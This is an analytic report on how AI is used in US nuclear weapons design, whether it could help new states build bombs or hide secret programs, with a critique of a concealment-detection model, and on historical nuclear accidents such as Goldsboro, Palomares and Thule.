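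A design agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps toward a goal. It sets up a simulation, runs it, reads the result, adjusts the inputs and tries again, while a human designer supervises. This saves more of the designer's time than the computer's. Livermore has publicly described an agent for designing the targets used in laser fusion experiments, which the NNSA's weapons simulation program helps pay for. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* reports that Jon Belof, the physicist in charge, spoke of semi-autonomous systems working alongside a human. Other uses are more routine. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* reports that young engineers at Sandia are building an assistant that will look for missing parameters and formatting mistakes in design files.

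The laboratories also use general-purpose models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, which it moved to a classified network in August 2025, and the models can now use some of the most sensitive US weapons data, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* quotes Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, as saying that the secure network lets staff ask the models questions they would not want to ask in the open, "because it might actually get the answer right." Webster is one of the few people who could recognize a right answer, and he evidently thinks a commercial model might contain valuable information about weapons, although his remark is not a test result.

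### The Genesis Mission and Aires Tide

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It is a Department of Energy program to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experiments with AI, much of it from private companies. The department's first list of goals, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, has 26 entries. Seven focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

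Three of the seven entries concern threats from others: responding to a nuclear emergency, tracing nuclear material to its origin, and detecting secret weapons programs. The other four concern the American arsenal. The department wants AI to make old test records searchable, schedule and steer experiments, speed up safety paperwork, and connect the laboratories that design warheads with the plants that make them. An eighth entry, on materials for "strategic deterrence," also serves the arsenal, so seven is a slight undercount.

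A later list of 33 challenges, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, goes further. One entry calls for AI agents to help design conventional and nuclear weapons, including complete systems, and to cut development "from years to months." This is an aspiration, and the department gives no example of a nuclear weapon developed that fast. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, said in May that the agency would spend $600 million on AI this year and run all its AI work through Genesis (Williams (2026), in *Remarks at SW21*).

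The program's first product is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a weapon would meet on the way to its target. AI tools helped engineers design its internal structure, place its sensors and improve its resistance to heat and stress. A 3D printer then made the body. NNSA (2026) says the work was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, and that the vehicle completed two test drops from 32,000 feet in May.

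Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the team designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, compared with the usual two years or so. That is nearly five times faster, not seven, although the two comparisons may cover different stages of the work. The five months began in October 2025, before Genesis existed. Neither organization separates the time saved by AI from the time saved by 3D printing, which produced the whole body in less than six days. Sandia also describes Aires Tide as a demonstration that will not go into production. The project is good evidence that the laboratories can make test equipment quickly, but a test vehicle, unlike a warhead, doesn't have to produce a nuclear explosion or be certified to do so.

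### Where the twentyfold speed-up comes from

Greg Mello directs the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization that opposes new warhead production. After attending an industry conference in January 2026, he reported that both Los Alamos and Livermore had made warhead design computation 20 times faster. The group has circulated this figure widely, and its *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast"* (2026) includes it in a passage about AI.

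According to Mello's earlier and more specific notes, in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Bulletin 373* (2026), Livermore's gain was to come from El Capitan and Los Alamos's from combining AI with Venado. Both gains were still in the future. Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons program, confirmed the Livermore part, telling SIGNAL Media that El Capitan is about 20 times faster than its predecessor and that this has greatly shortened three-dimensional design work. He added that Livermore did not buy the machine for AI and is "just jumping into" such techniques now. Livermore's twentyfold gain therefore comes from a better computer. AI may account for some of the Los Alamos figure, but that figure comes from notes of a spoken remark, and no published measurement supports it.

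As with a first bomb, faster design work shortens a program only where slow design work was delaying it. If designers spend two years of a ten-year program waiting for the computer, making the computer's work twenty times faster still leaves a program of just over eight years.

Much of the remaining time goes into building factories. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang 2026) summarizes official estimates that the main building of a new uranium plant in Tennessee is about six years late and that a South Carolina plant for plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, will not be ready until 2035. AI might help planners manage such projects, but faster simulations do not speed up construction.

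### The 2027 budget for faster weapons

The Trump administration wants to speed up the design and production of nuclear weapons. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $499 million for a new "rapid and advanced capabilities" program, up from $305 million for the offices it combines (Liang 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*). A separate $100 million would start work on future weapons. Liang finds hints of three new designs in the budget documents, one of them probably a bomb for attacking deeply buried targets.

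The $499 million requested for the rapid program is less than 2 percent of the $27.4 billion requested for nuclear weapons activities, and about a tenth of the $4.9 billion for plutonium pit production. AI is one of the program's tools, but the budget does not show how much of the money would pay for it. Williams wants the program to cut the time needed to field a new weapon from ten years or more to five, and to produce two new nuclear capabilities by 2028.

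The fastest recent success was the first B61-13 bomb, which the NNSA finished almost a year early. No one has said that it depended on AI. Williams attributed the speed to managers' instructions to accept more risk to the program, and to the staff's response. According to Mello's notes, the NNSA also skipped flight tests it had previously required, because the bomb is based on a model it already understood well. An agency can save time this way with or without better software.

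### What is known about China and Russia

The Department of Energy justifies AI-assisted weapons design partly by pointing to adversaries' "clear intent to accelerate their own weapon development." It cites no evidence for this claim, and a country can speed up its weapons work without using AI. Neither China nor Russia publishes anything comparable to the NNSA's AI strategy or budget requests.

The evidence that China uses AI in weapons design is indirect. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, had kept acquiring Intel and Nvidia chips despite American export restrictions dating from 1997. This suggests strong demand for computing power, but not necessarily for AI, since the same chips can run ordinary simulations. Chinese and Russian designers have probably not ignored AI methods that are now standard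 in other branches of physics, but how far they have taken them is unknown.

Any advantage from AI would also depend on test data. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union conducted 715, but China has conducted only 45. Chinese designers may therefore have more reason to want better simulations but fewer test results to check them against.

### Whether AI could make the weapons safer

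As warheads age, their explosives and plastics deteriorate, their metals corrode, and their parts may no longer fit properly. Ahrens and colleagues propose comparing measurements from a weapon with its digital twin, a computer model of that weapon, so that AI can flag anything unusual. They also suggest that AI could help find the cause of a defect and discover explosives less likely to go off in a fire or crash.

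The best public evidence concerns new parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has built a system that photographs and measures each layer of a 3D-printed part during printing. According to its *AI at LLNL*, the laboratory demonstrated the system on a component too large for the usual scanner. Catching a manufacturing fault before a part goes into a weapon is useful, but no public example has emerged of AI finding a fault caused by aging in a warhead already in the stockpile, so that benefit is plausible but still conjectural.

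A fault can make a warhead unreliable without making it unsafe. Repairing a weapon that would fail to explode when used helps deterrence but doesn't reduce the chance of a nuclear accident. AI lowers accident risk only if it finds faults that could cause an unintended explosion or release of radioactive material, or if it leads to safer components that the NNSA then installs.

Some of the agency's other changes work against safety. At Los Alamos, the maximum annual radiation dose for workers has risen from 1 rem to 5, the legal limit, according to Mello's notes. Officials also spoke of removing about 2,000 employees from a program that checks the reliability of people in sensitive jobs. Genesis shares the aim of faster production, though these decisions did not require AI. The Department of Energy hopes AI will cut the time for planning and safety documents by more than half, which could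 free experts to examine real hazards more closely or leave them approving long analyses they have barely read.

### Whether confidence could outrun the evidence

A surrogate model trained on simulations reproduces their errors. If the simulation misrepresents how an old material behaves, the surrogate will too, and close agreement between the two won't be evidence about the real warhead. An agent that searches thousands of variants makes this worse, because it may settle on a design whose excellent results come from errors in the simulation.

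Ahrens and colleagues note that the NNSA has few full-scale experiments and limited test data. They recommend that the laboratories restrict AI to validated solutions or keep a human in the process until researchers can establish when to trust AI results. The Genesis plans also provide for human supervision. But one stated benefit of the plans is fewer costly physical tests, and those tests are the main way to discover that a simulation is wrong.

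Livermore and Los Alamos already review each other's weapons every year, which protects against one laboratory's blind spots as long as the two teams use different methods. Wilden reports that Los Alamos is under pressure to adopt common digital tools. If both laboratories came to rely on the same AI model, they could make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

AI can also make designers more cautious. With a fast surrogate, they can vary every uncertain quantity thousands of times and see how often a design fails, while the full simulation might allow only a few dozen attempts. Depending on how the laboratories use the surrogate, they could end up with more or less confidence than the evidence supports. The shortage of data is well documented, but no one has publicly identified a warhead that passed its review because of an AI error. The W87-1 is not an example, because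 the plan to certify it without a nuclear test relies mainly on conventional simulation and experiments.

### Arms competition and pressure to test

Officials say openly that they want rivals to notice how fast they can build new weapons. In his May speech, Williams called for new weapons in time to influence adversaries' decisions. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) argues that the United States is in a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race, and that being able to produce specialized nuclear weapons quickly will discourage Russia and China from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own.

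But Russian and Chinese planners can reason the same way. If the United States can field an unfamiliar weapon in five years, they have to prepare for weapons that do not exist yet, and a faster program of their own is an obvious precaution. Webster acknowledged that American modernization "has to be sensitive to how the rest of the world will react."

Faster production could in principle allow restraint. The United States keeps about 1,900 usable warheads off deployment, partly as insurance against technical failure or a change in the threat, and a government that trusted its factories to replace warheads quickly could keep fewer. Nothing in the NNSA's recent plans suggests such a reduction. There is good evidence, then, that the agency is using speed to compete, but much less that AI is driving the competition, because China's buildup and most of the American warhead programs began before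 Genesis.

AI could make nuclear testing either less or more likely. Better simulation weakens the technical case for a test, as long as designers stay close to what earlier tests covered. If AI encourages them to propose less familiar designs, militaries may want proof that those designs work, and a new test would also supply data for training and checking the models. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis" with other nuclear powers, but Liang reports that an NNSA memo from February 2026 still listed the next steps as undecided. No public evidence connects the announcement with AI, so the idea that AI-assisted design will bring back testing remains conjecture. If the United States did test, China would have a reason to follow, and it would probably learn more than the United States because it has conducted only 45 tests.

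## Whether easier weapons work would produce more nuclear-armed states

AI can speed up a nuclear weapons program only if a government decides to have one. Many states with capable scientists have decided against it, and most states have never seriously considered it. Whether easier weapons work would add to the nine nuclear-armed states therefore depends on how much the difficulty of the work explains why other states haven't built weapons.

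### Latency, hedging, hiding and sprinting

Analysts usually express nuclear latency as the time a state would need to build its first weapon after deciding to do so. That time depends on the state's fissile material, plants and specialists, and on whether anybody tries to stop the work, so estimates for the same country can differ by years. The scholar Scott Sagan called measuring latency directly a "quixotic goal," according to *Seeking the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by the political scientist Vipin Narang.

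A latent state may have no interest in nuclear weapons. The Netherlands has a large commercial enrichment plant, but its government shows no sign of wanting a bomb. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, has no enrichment plant or power reactor, but its crown prince has said that the kingdom would get a bomb if Iran did.

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2016) describes four strategies open to a government that wants a bomb or might want one later. A hedging state builds up nuclear technology, usually in a lawful civilian program, and postpones the decision about weapons. A hiding state has decided to build and works in secret, hoping to reveal a finished weapon. A sprinting state builds as fast as it can and accepts that others will notice. A state in sheltered pursuit has a powerful friend that tolerates its program and shields it from others, as the United States did for Israel in the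 1960s.

Governments hedge for different reasons. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* reports that Narang calls Argentina and Brazil technical hedgers because they have some of the technology but have not turned it into weapons. Sweden and Switzerland were hard hedgers. They were less close to the United States but still decided against the bomb. Insurance hedgers keep the option in case an ally's protection fails. Narang counted Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran among current hedgers, but that was before the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

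AI would help a hiding state by letting it recruit fewer specialists, which would reduce the risk of leaks. It would save a sprinting state time only if design work was holding up the program. In a hedging state, AI could either encourage or discourage proliferation. Faster weaponization would bring the state closer to a bomb without any breach of the NPT, which might alarm its neighbors. But it would also give the state less reason to start early. A government that fears losing an ally's protection in ten years can wait if it is confident that it could build a bomb quickly.

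### Why capable states have no bomb

Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know how to produce fissile material from start to finish but have not built a weapon. Several rely on an ally. The United States promises to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a commitment that strategists call extended deterrence. The promise also gives the United States leverage over its allies. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea into giving up a secret weapons program by putting the alliance in question.

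The NPT adds a legal commitment and inspections. A member may withdraw but must give three months' notice, which warns other countries. Building a bomb brings sanctions and lost trade on top of the program's expense, and a country whose power stations run on imported uranium could lose its fuel supply. A government also has to consider whether an enemy would bomb its facilities before the weapon was ready.

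The political scientist Alexander Montgomery suggests in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany only explored the idea of a bomb, and Brazil and Argentina ran only limited programs, because they lacked a clear motive to go further. He admits that motivation is hard to study. A government that gave up because the work was too difficult may later prefer to say that it never wanted a bomb.

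AI could weaken two of these restraints, cost and the fear of attack, because both depend on how long a program lasts and how visible it is. The effect would be modest as long as producing fissile material still took years and required large plants. AI would not change the alliances or the treaty.

### Supply and demand

Most scholars accept that to acquire a nuclear bomb, a state must both want one and be able to build it, but they disagree over which condition is usually missing. Supply-side explanations of proliferation focus on the ability to build a bomb, and demand-side explanations focus on the desire for one. The disagreement matters here because AI mainly affects supply.

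Historically, the number of nuclear-armed states seems to have depended more on how many states wanted the weapons than on how hard they were to build. The number of states that could build nuclear weapons has grown for decades, while the number that have them has barely changed. Only North Korea has become a nuclear power since Pakistan's first tests in 1998. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, each improvement in computing, machine tools and scientific education should have led to new nuclear powers.

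Supply constraints explain more about the states that tried and failed. Iraq and Libya wanted the bomb for years and never got it. Montgomery cites research showing that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the state, tend to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they manage their programs badly. The states that most want a bomb are thus often not the ones best able to build it. AI would be most likely to produce new nuclear powers if it could make up for weak institutions, which is harder than answering physics questions.

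Demand for nuclear weapons can change quickly without any change in technology, as polling in South Korea shows. The East Asia Institute, a Seoul research organization, regularly asks whether the country should have nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat persists. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026), support fell from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 58.5 percent in 2023, after the United States strengthened its commitment to South Korea in the Washington Declaration. It rose to 71.4 percent in 2024, as North Korea and Russia grew closer. The fall is too large to be sampling error, though other events in 2023 may have contributed. A president who had to face the sanctions might also choose differently from the poll's respondents.

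### How hard new technology is to absorb

Montgomery doubts that new technology will do much to help even states that want nuclear weapons. He divides its spread into four stages, which are diffusion, in which a state gains access to the technology; adoption, in which it puts the technology to regular use; integration, in which it changes existing organizations to make the technology work; and stabilization, in which other states try to contain the result. A program can stall at any stage. Adoption often fails because the program lacks tacit knowledge, and integration fails when the program is badly run or its leaders aren't committed.

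Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's network, which sold equipment and plans made for nuclear work and so should have made proliferation easy. The plans Khan took from Europe were incomplete and described a complicated machine that its designers had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to get its version working, while states that developed simpler machines themselves needed two years on average. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. Because all the customers used similar parts, Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for. They followed a shipment to Libya from the factory and had it stopped in 2003.

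Montgomery concludes that the Khan network slowed proliferation overall. That may go too far, since nobody knows how Iran's program would have developed without Khan, and North Korea made good use of the enrichment equipment it bought. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so its first bomb did not come from that equipment.

Allison and Herzog answer that AI differs from centrifuge parts. Companies sell it for general use, so most states will already have people who use it well, much as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone force. A language model can also explain a design choice or help find a fault, which Khan's documents could not do. Their reply is fair as far as adoption goes. One of Khan's customers who could have asked questions about the plans might have noticed sooner that they were poor.

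It is less convincing about integration. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same organization, and that bureaucratic inertia slows even capable states. Lack of data is a further obstacle to using AI in producing fissile material. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) argues that AI could predict equipment failures and improve efficiency in enrichment and reprocessing plants, but only if the operators have data from the machines. Established producers have years of such data, but the newcomers that would add to the number of nuclear-armed states have none.

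### A model of concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model to estimate how many secret weapons programs might escape detection over ten years. They offer it as an aid to thinking about policy, not as a forecast.

They score states' ability to conceal a program (P) and the world's ability to detect one (D) on the same abstract scale. P starts at 20 and D at 50. The difference is the relative advantage:

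relative advantage = P − D

It starts at −30, and a positive value means concealment is ahead. Allison and Herzog chose the scores, which are not direct measurements, to reflect the common view that detection now has a comfortable lead.

Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years and g is the speed of growth. Detection improves in steps because governments have tended to invest in it after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. In the standard version, D rises to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7.

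The relative advantage determines the chance of detecting an attempt:

probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × relative advantage))

At the starting value of −30, detection is almost certain. When the two sides are level it is 55 percent, and when concealment is 10 points ahead it is about 12 percent. It never falls below 10 percent, on the reasoning that any program might give itself away. (A simpler version printed earlier in the article has a sign the wrong way round, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved.)

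Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that states begin secret programs at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The expected number of undetected attempts, R, adds up over the decade:

R = ∫ 0.05 × (1 − probability of detection) dt, from year 0 to year 10

In the slow case, AI levels off and concealment at first doubles about every three years, so g is 0.23. Concealment catches up with detection when P reaches 55. Setting P to 55 in its formula gives 5e^(−0.23t) = 120/55 − 1 = 1.18, so t is 6.27 years. Until then detectors find nearly every attempt, but soon afterwards they miss about 90 percent. The upgrade in year 7 brings detection almost level with concealment again, but only briefly. If the miss rate jumped straight to 90 percent at 6.27 years, the expected number of undetected attempts would be the remaining 3.73 years × 0.05 attempts a year × 0.9, or 0.17. The full calculation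 in the article also gives 0.17. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is therefore 1 − e^(−0.17), or 16 percent.

In the other cases, concealment can improve faster, and detection can get three large upgrades, in years 1, 3 and 6, that add 32 points instead of 9 and make detection more sensitive to small differences. States can also become more willing to try as concealment pulls ahead of detection, which Allison and Herzog call opportunism.

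| Growth of concealment | Early doubling time | Standard version | Better detection | Opportunism | Better detection and opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 years | 0.17 | under 0.01 | 0.17 | under 0.01 |
| Faster | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fastest | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The figures are the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. Better detection almost eliminates these when concealment improves slowly, because concealment never catches up within the decade. When concealment improves fastest, better detection achieves very little unless opportunism is also present. Allison and Herzog conclude that if concealment improved that fast, governments would gain more from restricting access to the technology or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb. In a later article, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog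 and Potter add that AI companies' decisions about releasing advanced models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

### What drives the results

If there are 0.05 attempts a year and each has at least a 10 percent chance of being detected, the number of undetected attempts in ten years cannot average more than 10 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.45, however good concealment becomes. The fastest case, at 0.40, is close to that limit. It exceeds the slow case by 0.23 undetected attempts per decade, or about one more every 43 years.

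The figure of 1.44 is possible only because the number of attempts rises. Under opportunism the yearly rate becomes:

0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (relative advantage − 40)))]

When concealment is 40 points ahead, states make attempts at 2.5 times the original rate, and with a much larger lead the rate approaches four times the original. Allison and Herzog have in mind two or three states that had previously held back. They say they based these settings on plausibility, not precedent. The 1.44 figure therefore can't serve as evidence that easier weapons work would tempt more states to try, because the calculation assumes this.

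The basic rate of 0.05 a year is also uncertain, and every figure in the table rises or falls in proportion to it. Allison and Herzog reach it by giving each of about ten capable states a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret program in any year. As a check, they count four secret programs discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding those of Iraq and North Korea, which began earlier, leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. The two methods give similar rates, but they cover different countries. Syria was hardly among the ten most capable states, and it built its reactor with North Korean help. The count also misses any programs that were never discovered.

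The growth rates are a more serious problem. Allison and Herzog base the fastest rate on estimates that some AI capabilities double every seven months, and they apply it to every part of concealing a weapons program. But AI mostly helps to hide design work, which was already hard to see, and does little to hide an enrichment plant. If concealment improved a third as fast as AI, the fastest case would look much like the faster one. They also assume that detection improves on the same schedule however fast AI advances. They defend this by pointing to the slow pace of international agencies, but well-funded intelligence services can buy the same commercial models as everyone else.

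Each attempt in the model also faces detection only once. A real program runs for years, and in any of them a defector or a suspicious purchase could expose it. If the lowest chance of detection, 10 percent, applied separately to each year of a six-year program, the program's chance of escaping detection would fall from 90 percent to 53 percent (0.9^6).

The detection floor matters less than Allison and Herzog suggest in one passage of the article. By their formula, raising it from 10 to 15 percent would lower the share of attempts that go undetected when concealment is far ahead from 90 to 85 percent. That is a reduction of about 6 percent, whereas they write that the change would halve the risk in the fastest cases.

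An undetected attempt may also fail to produce an arsenal, because the state may lose interest, run out of money or fail technically, as Libya did. Some detected attempts do produce arsenals. Other governments knew about North Korea's program for years before its first test and could not stop it. The model therefore doesn't estimate the number of new nuclear-armed states, which could be higher or lower than the number of undetected attempts. When Allison and Herzog varied their settings one at a time, the strength of opportunism had the largest effect on the results, so their calculation depends more on how governments would respond to better concealment than on how good the technology is.

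### AI for finding secret programs

Inspectors already use AI. He and Degtyarev cite research showing that the IAEA uses it to sort information, detect changes and process text. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining data on ground tremors, sound waves and traces of radioactive material in the air. Intelligence agencies search trade and shipping records for purchases that make sense only as part of a weapons program.

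The model leaves out one advantage that detectors have. A secret program has to hide its purchases, construction, recruits and waste heat, while a detector needs to notice only one of them. In Montgomery's example, heat from the building probably helped reveal a suspected enrichment site at Kangson in North Korea. A plant filled with 3D-printed machines would give off just as much heat. AI could help by comparing signs that different teams now examine separately, such as an odd equipment order and a new building near a power line.

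Trials have had mixed results. In one that Montgomery describes, a machine learning system searched news articles for signs of proliferation but missed known cases. That work dates from 2021, and current language models would probably do much better, although a state can plant false stories or doctored images. As with the nuclear classifier, most alerts would be false alarms because real cases are rare, and people would have to check the alerts.

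Inspecting a nuclear site in person requires the host government's permission, which AI can't supply. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the bombed sites in Iran, but that satellites were no substitute for access on the ground, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Satellite images can show that a tunnel entrance is still blocked, but not how much uranium is behind it.

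### Which states might be next

The states below are those whose future nuclear status attracts the most discussion. Their inclusion doesn't mean that any of them has decided to build a weapon.

| State | Technical position | Main restraint | What could increase demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Stock of highly enriched uranium, but badly damaged plants | Threat of further attack | A belief that only a bomb would prevent another war |
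| Saudi Arabia | No enrichment plant or power reactor | Lack of capability, ties to Washington | An Iranian bomb |
| South Korea | Large reactor industry, but no enrichment plant | American alliance, risk of sanctions | Loss of confidence in American protection |
| Japan | Enrichment plant and separated plutonium | American alliance, public opposition | Loss of American protection, or a South Korean bomb |
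| Turkey | Reactors under construction, but no enrichment plant | NATO membership | An Iranian or Saudi bomb |
| Germany | Commercial enrichment plant | NATO membership, treaty commitments | American withdrawal from Europe |

**Iran** is the closest to having usable material. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade, and Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to AP's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026). The IAEA believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reports that Grossi said in November the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. Iran says its program is peaceful. It refuses to let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and other conditions are met, and some Iranians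 want the country to leave the NPT.

AI could make the most difference in Iran's case, since Iran already has highly enriched uranium. But Iran would first have to recover the uranium and enrich it further, under surveillance by American and Israeli satellites and within reach of their aircraft. An AI model would do little to shorten that stage, which is also the most dangerous one for Iran.

**Saudi Arabia** is much further from a bomb. In July 2026 it signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which Washington could transfer the technology. The Arms Control Association's *Letter from Nonproliferation Experts on the Flawed U.S. Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) says enrichment would stay below 5 percent at first but could later rise to 20 percent. More than two dozen specialists signed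 the letter. Their strongest objection is that Saudi Arabia would not have to accept the IAEA's additional protocol, so inspectors could not insist on visiting an undeclared site. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States.

The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that US intelligence concluded in September that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Supporters of the deal reply that its safeguards are adequate and that Saudi Arabia might otherwise turn to China or Russia. A Senate vote was still pending in early December, and the deal will take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress block it, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Even if it takes effect, the plants could take many years to build, according to Cyprus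 Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). If the United States did transfer enrichment technology, that would add far more to Saudi Arabia's capacity to develop nuclear weapons than any chatbot would.

**South Korea** has the strongest public support for a bomb. A Gallup Korea poll in August 2026 found 65 percent in favor and 30 percent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Even among people who did not think North Korea might start a war, 58 percent were in favor, which suggests that some want the weapons for status or independence as well as defense. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026) that the government has repeatedly said it won't build them because of the threat of sanctions. In May the government announced plans for at least three nuclear-powered submarines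 that would run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons. Similarly, 58 percent of Americans in a poll supported South Korean nuclear submarines, but 71 percent opposed a South Korean bomb, according to The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026).

Europe is debating how far it can still rely on the United States. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to help protect other European states, according to Perry World House. More French warheads would not add a nuclear-armed state, even if France based some of them in Germany or Poland under its own custody. The policy could reduce demand for new national arsenals if it reassured France's neighbors. A German arsenal would break the 1990 treaty on reunification, in which Germany reaffirmed its renunciation of nuclear weapons.

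These four debates concern access for inspectors, the right to enrich uranium and the reliability of the United States. AI has no visible part in them, and nobody publicly argues that a country should or should not build a bomb because the design work has become easier. When diplomats raise AI at NPT meetings, they mostly discuss command and control. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* describes such warnings from Thailand, Brazil and Kazakhstan.

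A government that planned to use AI in a secret weapons program would be unlikely to announce it, so public silence about AI is weak evidence of what laboratories are doing. It is better evidence about motives, because South Korean and Saudi politicians argue openly for a bomb, citing North Korea, Iran and the United States.

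## Nuclear accidents and false alarms since 1945

No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and no government has launched one on a false alarm. The evidence on how either could happen comes from near misses, but it is hard to say which events could have ended in an explosion or a war. Every day, warning sensors pick up things that resemble missile launches. In a report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences of American duty officers between January 1979 and June 1980, and 147 more about possible threats to North America. These conferences were too common for each to count as a near miss. A more useful test is how many other things would have had to go wrong before a weapon exploded, and most disputes about individual cases are about that number.

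A nuclear accident is not always a near miss by this test. A warhead can fall off a truck, for example, without coming close to exploding. A false alarm can make war more likely even if no weapon moves.

Researchers sort the cases in different ways. Bennett separates 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, or may have considered it, from 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near use between 1962 and 2002 and leaves out weapon accidents. Sorting the cases by what failed gives four groups: the weapon or its carrier, the warning system, judgment or control in a crisis, and routine handling.

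### Weapon accidents

In 1958 a military briefer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion with the newest bombs, properly controlled, "approaches zero." In older bombs the fissile material stayed separate until the crew armed the weapon. The new "sealed-pit" bombs were always complete. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, wanted to keep some of these bombs in the air, ready for war, so any crash of a plane carrying one would involve a complete bomb.

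**Goldsboro, 1961.** In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Both were set to "safe," but the breakup triggered several steps that normally required a crew member, and both bombs began to arm. One landed almost intact and did not explode because a switch was still in the safe position. The other fell without a working parachute, and the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the switch needed to work. The danger lasted only minutes. These details come from a Sandia investigation published in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, first wrote that the second bomb had come closer to exploding, but corrected this after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser.

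People still disagree about whether engineering or luck prevented a catastrophe at Goldsboro. The switch in the first bomb worked as designed. But Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, according to Connecticut Public (2013). The case for luck is strong, because the same type of switch had failed in other incidents and the crash turned the one in the second bomb.

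**Palomares, 1966, and Thule, 1968.** In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven crew members. Conventional explosives in at least two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium over the area. Another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover it. Two years later a B-52 crashed on sea ice near the American air base at Thule, Greenland. One crew member died, and all four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris.

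Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, because designers had tried to ensure that explosives going off at a single point, as they might in a crash, would not set off a nuclear reaction. That safeguard does not stop plutonium from spreading, so both sites needed a major cleanup. The main dispute about Thule is over what the searchers failed to find. A BBC story suggested that an entire bomb was missing, while the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen argues, convincingly in the National Security Archive's view, that only one uranium component was missing.

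The bomber that crashed near Thule was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that its crew could tell headquarters if an attack had silenced the station. Scott Sagan points out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear accidents and false warnings, that a nuclear explosion in such a crash could have looked like the attack the crew was supposed to report. Sandia engineers had warned in 1959 that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a war. The United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert after the crash.

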